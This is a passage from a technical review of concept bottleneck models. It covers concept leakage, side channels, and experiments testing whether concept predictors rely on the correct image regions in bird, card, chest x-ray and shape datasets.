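The data fix the first term on the right, so training can lower the loss only by raising the second term, the information about the answer that R adds to the concepts. An ordinary chain with yes/no corrections has no R, so the extra loss just trains the head on true concepts, as independent training does.

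The derivation assumes that information about each concept stays where a correction can change it, though no term in the loss directly requires this. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that networks tend to learn simple solutions, and that using the unit a correction sets is simpler than storing the concept again elsewhere. To support this, Espinosa Zarlenga trained a network with the correction loss but no concept loss, treating 22 ordinary units as if they were concepts. The network learned to respond to corrections, and the units predicted their assigned concepts with an average AUC of 0.81.

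That experiment also weakens the defence. The network with a concept AUC of 0.81 responded well to corrections, but it would have given noticeably worse explanations than the main leaky model and the independent model, which both had concept AUCs of about 0.94. Responsiveness to corrections is useful, but it can't substitute for interpretability.

Results on other datasets show that it matters where the information is stored. With only nine of 85 animal concepts, ordinary joint models trained with the extra loss were more accurate than independent ones before any correction. Their accuracy then dropped as corrections overwrote the values that stored the outside information. On a dataset of 717 kinds of scene with about 20 images each, Espinosa Zarlenga randomly switched off 75% of the unlabelled units during training to keep them from memorising the images.

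Espinosa Zarlenga objects that critics rarely define interpretability, which makes their claims about it impossible to test. Espinosa Zarlenga also says that when concepts are missing, even a model without leakage cannot fully explain its predictions. This confuses explaining why a bird is a crow with explaining why the model answered "crow". A strict model with too few bird concepts can't do the first, and it will often name the wrong species. But its concepts do fully explain its answer, since the head receives nothing else. A leaky model is correct more often, but its concepts explain its answers less completely.

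Which property matters more depends on the use. A radiologist who corrects findings to get a better grade can use a leaky model if her corrections don't erase other useful information. A developer looking for likely causes of errors can also use a partial explanation.

If a company tells a customer that it rejected a payment because of a "suspicious device" and a "suspicious email", an unlabelled unit should not have decided the case. An auditor who checks a list of concepts for signs of discrimination also needs to rule out the influence of unlabelled units, because a model can use race or gender through them even if neither is on the list. Researchers who read the head's weights to learn which findings predict a disease also need strict concept values, as Mahinpei and colleagues' experiment with the missing third concept showed.

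Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that safety concerns about shortcuts, fairness and privacy are legitimate but sets them aside as problems of neural networks in general. Although they are general, a strict concept layer is one of the few designs that limit what can reach the final decision, and leakage removes that limit. Espinosa Zarlenga also notes that leakage may severely affect corrections when new data differ from the training data. A hospital with different x-ray machines would therefore need to test a leaky model again, even if doctors' corrections had worked well elsewhere.

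The two sides agree more on design than their titles suggest. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* proposes, as future work, adding an unlabelled value to hold useful information from outside the concepts, so that each named value can carry only its own concept. Havasi and colleagues built a similar model in 2022, with hard concepts and a side channel of 20 yes/no units for the hospital data and 100 for the bird data. Correcting its concepts worked about as well as in a model with the complete concept set, except when the bird model had only one or two groups of concepts.

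Their design also includes a small network that predicts the side channel's values from the concepts alone. With its output in place of the real side channel, the model gives the answer that the concepts support. Comparing the two modes yields an estimate of how complete the concept set is:

C = I(y; c) / I(y; c, x)

The score is the information the concepts carry about the answer, divided by the information the concepts and the input carry about it together. It reaches 1 when the input adds nothing to the concepts. On the bird data, the score reached 1 before the head had all the concepts it needed for its best accuracy, because some labels describe features that a photograph doesn't show, such as the colour of a hidden belly. Havasi and colleagues suggest using the side channel when accuracy has priority and a partial explanation is enough, and switching to the concepts-only answer when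 a person must know everything that contributed to the decision.

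## Whether concepts are predicted from the right part of the input

A network can predict a concept such as "red leg" correctly by recognising the species, for instance from the bird's head, without using the leg. This problem is separate from leakage, because it can occur even if the value for "red leg" is a plain 0 or 1 with no extra information about the answer, and even if the network learned the concept without any answer loss.

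### Why concept labels don't settle the question

Suppose that in the training photographs, every species with red legs also has a striped head, and no other species does. One concept predictor uses the leg and another uses the bird's head:

| Photograph | Species-level label for "red leg" | Predictor using the leg | Predictor using the bird's head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red legs, striped head | Present | Present | Present |
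| Grey legs, plain head | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Striped head, legs out of view | Present | Uncertain | Present |
| Red legs, plain head (never in the data) | Present | Present | Absent |

The two predictors agree in the first two rows, so neither the concept loss nor the concept accuracy distinguishes them. In the third row, the wrong predictor scores as more accurate because the label is assigned per class. Only the last row reveals its error, and test photographs of the same species contain no bird like the one in that row.

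*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* gives a theorem about concepts that occur together. Suppose a network predicts some concepts perfectly. There are s conditions on those concepts, such as "the head is striped", and each holds in at least a share β of the images. Whenever one of them holds, the remaining concept takes a particular value in at least 1 − α of cases. According to the theorem, a predictor that uses only the other concepts can then get the remaining one wrong at most

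α + (1 − β)^s

of the time. With α = 0.02, β = 0.3 and ten conditions, the bound is about 5%. The second term is the chance that no condition holds, and it treats the conditions as independent. If all ten always held together, none would hold in 70% of the images, and the error could be far higher. The theorem also shows only that an accurate shortcut exists, not that training finds it.

### Saliency maps of bird models

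A saliency map scores each pixel by how much it contributed to a prediction. Margeloiu and colleagues made such maps for a joint and an independent bird model using the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients, and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image. For "leg colour", none of the three methods highlighted the leg in either model. For "wing pattern", the maps covered the whole bird. Both models predicted the concepts correctly on these images. The examples are individual photographs from the training set, so they don't show how often the problem occurs.

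Furby and colleagues (2023) used layer-wise relevance propagation to trace each concept's score back to the pixels. In all four of their models, relevance spread over most of the bird, and the eyes were often among the strongest points. The relevance maps for "brown crown" and "pointed wings" on the same wren looked alike.

They also measured the distance between the most relevant pixel and the body part named in the concept, which the bird dataset marks with a point. For the independent model, this distance averaged around 100 pixels in images 299 pixels wide, although the model's concept accuracy was 96.85%. With Integrated Gradients, the average was about a third longer.

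The model was the same, so that difference comes from the saliency method. A map spread over the whole bird may mean that the network uses the whole bird, or that the method blurs the evidence. Margeloiu and colleagues suspect that existing saliency methods are poorly suited to concept models. *SL-CBM* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) cites studies that found such methods often unfaithful to the model they explain. The maps therefore give reason to suspect that concepts are predicted from the wrong part of the input, but testing this requires other methods.

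### Changing the input instead

A more direct test is to change part of an image and record how the concept value changes. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* defines a concept's local region as the smallest set of input features that determines the concept, and tests whether changes outside that region affect the concept value.

The strictest test searches for the pixel changes outside a concept's region that alter the concept value most. The researchers applied it to pictures of one to eight shapes, each a triangle or a square. The concepts represent which shape is at each position, and the shapes are independent, so one gives no information about another. All the networks predicted the concepts with perfect accuracy after training, yet changes to the other shapes could move a concept value by at least 0.4 on average, and by more than 0.9 in seven-layer networks. Deeper networks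 did worse even when the researchers held the number of weights constant. Neither weight penalties nor training on altered images brought the average change below 0.6 without reducing accuracy.

This test is weak evidence about ordinary images, because the search can produce pixel patterns that never occur in practice. A less extreme test covers a region with a black patch. If the model uses the right region, covering it should change the concept value much more than covering an unrelated region does. The table gives the average change, on a scale from 0 to 1.

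| Model and data | Right region hidden | Unrelated region hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chain, shapes | 0.500 | 0.052 |
| Concept embeddings, shapes | 0.380 | 0.355 |
| Ordinary chain, everyday photographs | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| Ordinary chain, birds | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| Concept embeddings, birds | 0.035 | 0.034 |

The seven-layer chain in the first row had the worst possible score on the harsh test, 1.0, but relied almost entirely on the right shape when the researchers hid parts of the image. The embedding model did better on the harsh test, at 0.72, but much worse when parts were hidden. On the bird images, it made almost no difference which part the patch covered. One bird's predicted tail colour stayed the same when its tail was hidden. Black patches are unusual in themselves, which could have affected the results, but patches in the average colour gave similar results.

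Saralajew and colleagues built a network in which each concept score comes from a single patch of 33 by 33 pixels, the one that scores highest, so they could locate the evidence exactly without a saliency method. They trained the network on concepts alone, once with species-level labels and once with the original annotations of each photograph. The table shows how often the centre of the patch lay within about 34 pixels of the right body part, in images 224 pixels wide.

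| Body part | Species-level labels | Labels for each photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Head and bill | 80% | 59% |
| Body | 18% | 46% |
| Wing | 21% | 39% |
| Tail | 1% | 8% |
| Leg | 3% | 4% |

These figures cover only cases where the part was visible and the network predicted the concept correctly. When trained on species-level labels, the network mostly recognised body, wing and tail concepts from the bird's head, which is the best clue to the species. Training on labels for each photograph reduced this reliance on the head but hardly helped with legs, which Margeloiu and colleagues' maps had also missed.

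The network is not a joint model, and its small patches reduce its concept accuracy. That accuracy was 90.4%, compared with 95.8% for a similar network that could use the whole image. With patches of 9 by 9 pixels, it fell to 76.2%, because patches that small can't contain a shape or a pattern.

Saralajew and colleagues tested a concept embedding model by blurring the part of the image that each concept describes. The concept probability fell by only 0.034 on average, 0.017 more than when they blurred a random area. But blurring that part changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases, and a user would have seen almost nothing in the concept list to explain the new prediction.

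### Birds with one feature replaced

*SUB* (Bader, Girrbach and colleagues, 2025) tests the decisive case from the first table, a bird with a familiar feature in an unfamiliar combination. Its 38,400 pictures, made with an image generator, show 33 species with one feature replaced, for example a blue jay with a yellow crown. A vision-language model and human reviewers removed unsuccessful pictures. When shown the yellow-crowned jay, a concept bottleneck model predicted exactly the concepts of an ordinary blue jay, including the blue crown.

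The table gives the percentage of cases in which each model detected the new feature, and the percentage in which it did not report the old one. Averaging the two prevents a model from scoring well by predicting "absent" most of the time, since always doing so would score 0 on the first and 100 on the second, for an average of 50.

| Model | New feature detected | Old feature not reported | Average |
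|---|---|---|---|
| Joint, species-level labels | 34.3 | 54.0 | 44 |
| Joint, labels for each photograph | 27.1 | 67.1 | 47 |
| Independent, species-level labels | 40.8 | 51.6 | 46 |
| Independent, labels for each photograph | 32.8 | 73.6 | 53 |
| Concept embeddings | 45.7 | 87.2 | 66 |
| People | 94.0 | 96.8 | 95 |

Random yes/no guesses would score 50 in every column. The joint model with species-level labels scored lower than that, although its predictions of the same features in ordinary photographs were 96.1% accurate. Generated pictures may differ from photographs in other ways that lower a network's accuracy, but people had little trouble with them.

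Labels for each photograph made the models less likely to detect the new feature, and Bader and colleagues conclude that models trained on either kind of label infer concepts from the species. The averages slightly favor the per-photograph labels, especially in the independent model, but models trained on them are still far from reliable.

### Accurate labels and varied combinations

The original bird annotations are noisy, and features still occur together within a species, so the bird results don't show what good labels could achieve. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues tested this with images of playing cards in *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (2024). Each of their 10,000 images shows three cards, the concepts are the cards present, and the answer is the type of poker hand. All the labels are correct, and every labelled card is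 visible.

The card data has three versions. In the first, cards are drawn at random from all 52. The second balances the types of hand, which makes some cards appear together more often. In the third, each type of hand always consists of the same three cards, as with species-level labels. The two and four of hearts, for instance, appear only in the straight flush and always together, so the network can't learn from the labels which is which.

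Furby and colleagues used relevance propagation again and measured the share of each concept's positive relevance that fell on the right card. In the first two versions, this share was between 70% and 80% for most cards. In a network of the same design trained without concept labels, it was 30% to 40%, about what an even spread over three cards would give. With fixed hands, the share was low for most concepts, even though this version had the highest concept accuracy, at 99.99%. The four of clubs and the four of spades were exceptions. The four of clubs appeared in two types of hand with different companions, so training favoured recognising the card itself.

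The same saliency method that spread relevance over whole birds highlighted the right cards, so the objection that saliency maps blur the evidence doesn't always hold. Cards are an easier case than feathers, though, because they have clear borders.

Furby and colleagues also calculated the Oracle Impurity Score, a check that doesn't need saliency maps. The score was 0.21 for random cards, 0.19 for balanced hands and 0.26 for fixed hands, with standard deviations of 0.02 to 0.03. This order fits the maps, but the differences are small for such a noisy score.

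The evidence from medical images is mixed. Furby and colleagues trained models on CheXpert, a collection of 224,316 chest x-rays with 13 concepts such as "fracture" and "support devices". A program had extracted the training labels from radiology reports, and the researchers counted uncertain findings as present. With labels for each x-ray, different concepts had clearly different saliency maps. When the researchers kept only x-rays with a few fixed combinations of findings, all the concepts in an image had similar maps. Even the best concepts had less than 40% of their relevance inside the areas that radiologists had outlined. For "lung opacity", the model trained on fixed combinations scored higher than the model trained on labels for each x-ray, possibly because it used the same lung area for every concept.

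Furby and colleagues recommend accurate labels and many different combinations of concepts. The locality experiments support the recommendation to use many combinations. On shapes, birds and everyday photographs, training on more of the available combinations made a concept's values more similar across images with the same label for that concept.

### Swapped backgrounds

A model that predicts beak or wing concepts from the background is also using the wrong part of the input. In the test described earlier on TravelingBirds, Koh and colleagues' dataset with swapped backgrounds, the joint model had a species error of 0.482, compared with 0.627 for the standard network.

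Koh and colleagues attribute the result to species sharing concepts. If all robins appear against the sky in training, a model can use the sky to predict "robin". But many species have black wings, and they appear against different backgrounds, so no single background is a good clue to "black wings". The wings themselves look similar in all these pictures, which makes them a more useful clue for a concept predictor.

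This makes the shortcut harder to learn but doesn't remove it. In the training set, the background determines the species and the species determines all 112 labels, so a network could still learn which backgrounds go with black wings. The joint model seems to have done this to some extent. Its concept error was 6.9%, compared with 3.1% on ordinary photographs, or nearly eight wrong concepts per picture instead of three or four.

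Koh and colleagues warn that the benefit depends on the concepts and on what changes between training and use. It would probably shrink if each concept belonged to a single species, since a background could then predict the concept as easily as the species. Leaving useful information out of the concept set creates another difficulty. *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (2025) repeated the test with a complete and an incomplete concept set, and introduced a variant of concept embeddings that reduces the influence of image-specific information when a concept prediction is uncertain. This variant did better on the new backgrounds than the models it was compared with when the concept set was incomplete, but a probabilistic concept model did better with the complete set before any corrections.

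The concepts can even describe the background. Bénard and colleagues trained models to tell waterbirds from landbirds, using a concept list that included types of scenery, and the linear model relied on the scenery. When they retrained it on bird concepts only, accuracy rose by about 13 percentage points on the groups it had handled worst. The concept list was also useful here because the scenery concepts were listed by name, so a developer could identify the shortcut and remove it.

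### Tying concepts to image regions

Several recent models link each concept to a specific part of the image. *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025) learns a typical local image feature for each concept and uses it to find the region to predict that concept from. *Spatially Grounded Concept Bottleneck Models via Part-Factorized Attention* (2026) assigns each bird concept to a fixed body part.

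SL-CBM produces a map for every concept as part of its prediction. A pretrained image encoder computes features for each position in the image and for the image as a whole. A small layer then applies the same weighted sums at every position to give one map per concept. An attention module combines these maps with the whole image's similarity to each concept, and a linear classifier predicts the answer from the resulting concept values. Weighting the concept maps by the classifier's weights gives a map for the answer. Training uses answer and concept labels and a penalty that favours sparse maps, but no outlines of where the concepts are.

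Zhang and colleagues compared it with existing designs on RIVAL-10, a set of about 26,000 images in ten classes with outlines for 18 visual attributes. CSS, which uses the same type of encoder, was the closest competitor. All figures are percentages, and the last three are weighted by the accuracy of the answers.

| Measure | CSS | SL-CBM |
|---|---|---|
| Answer accuracy | 98.68 | 99.11 |
| Concept accuracy | 85.69 | 90.16 |
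| Overlap as a share of the highlighted and outlined areas together | 17.13 | 16.21 |
| Dice score, another measure of overlap | 25.76 | 24.44 |
| Overlap as a share of the highlighted area | 39.32 | 44.57 |

Zhang and colleagues say that SL-CBM locates concepts better than the other methods, but for individual concepts it does better than CSS only on the last measure. A larger share of what SL-CBM highlights falls inside the outlined region, but it covers less of that region than CSS does. The comparison also mixes two effects, because CSS's maps come from Grad-CAM, a separate saliency method, while SL-CBM produces its own.

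A prediction may depend on pixels that the built-in map doesn't highlight. In a deep network, the description of one position can contain information from the rest of the image, and Saralajew and colleagues note that such internal maps don't necessarily line up with the input. SL-CBM's concept values also depend on a summary of the whole image. The patch network avoids both problems, but it often used the bird's head to predict concepts about other parts.

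On birds, with a smaller encoder, SL-CBM had a concept accuracy of 83.7% and a species accuracy of 60.9%. The next best model, PCBM, had 69.4% and 58.9%. Correcting concepts reduced SL-CBM's errors but increased those of both competitors. The sparsity penalty needs tuning, because a very high weight left the maps too sparse for the network to learn well. An optional loss term, meant to give similar images more similar concept values, made answer accuracy and overlap less stable, so Zhang and colleagues left it out by default.
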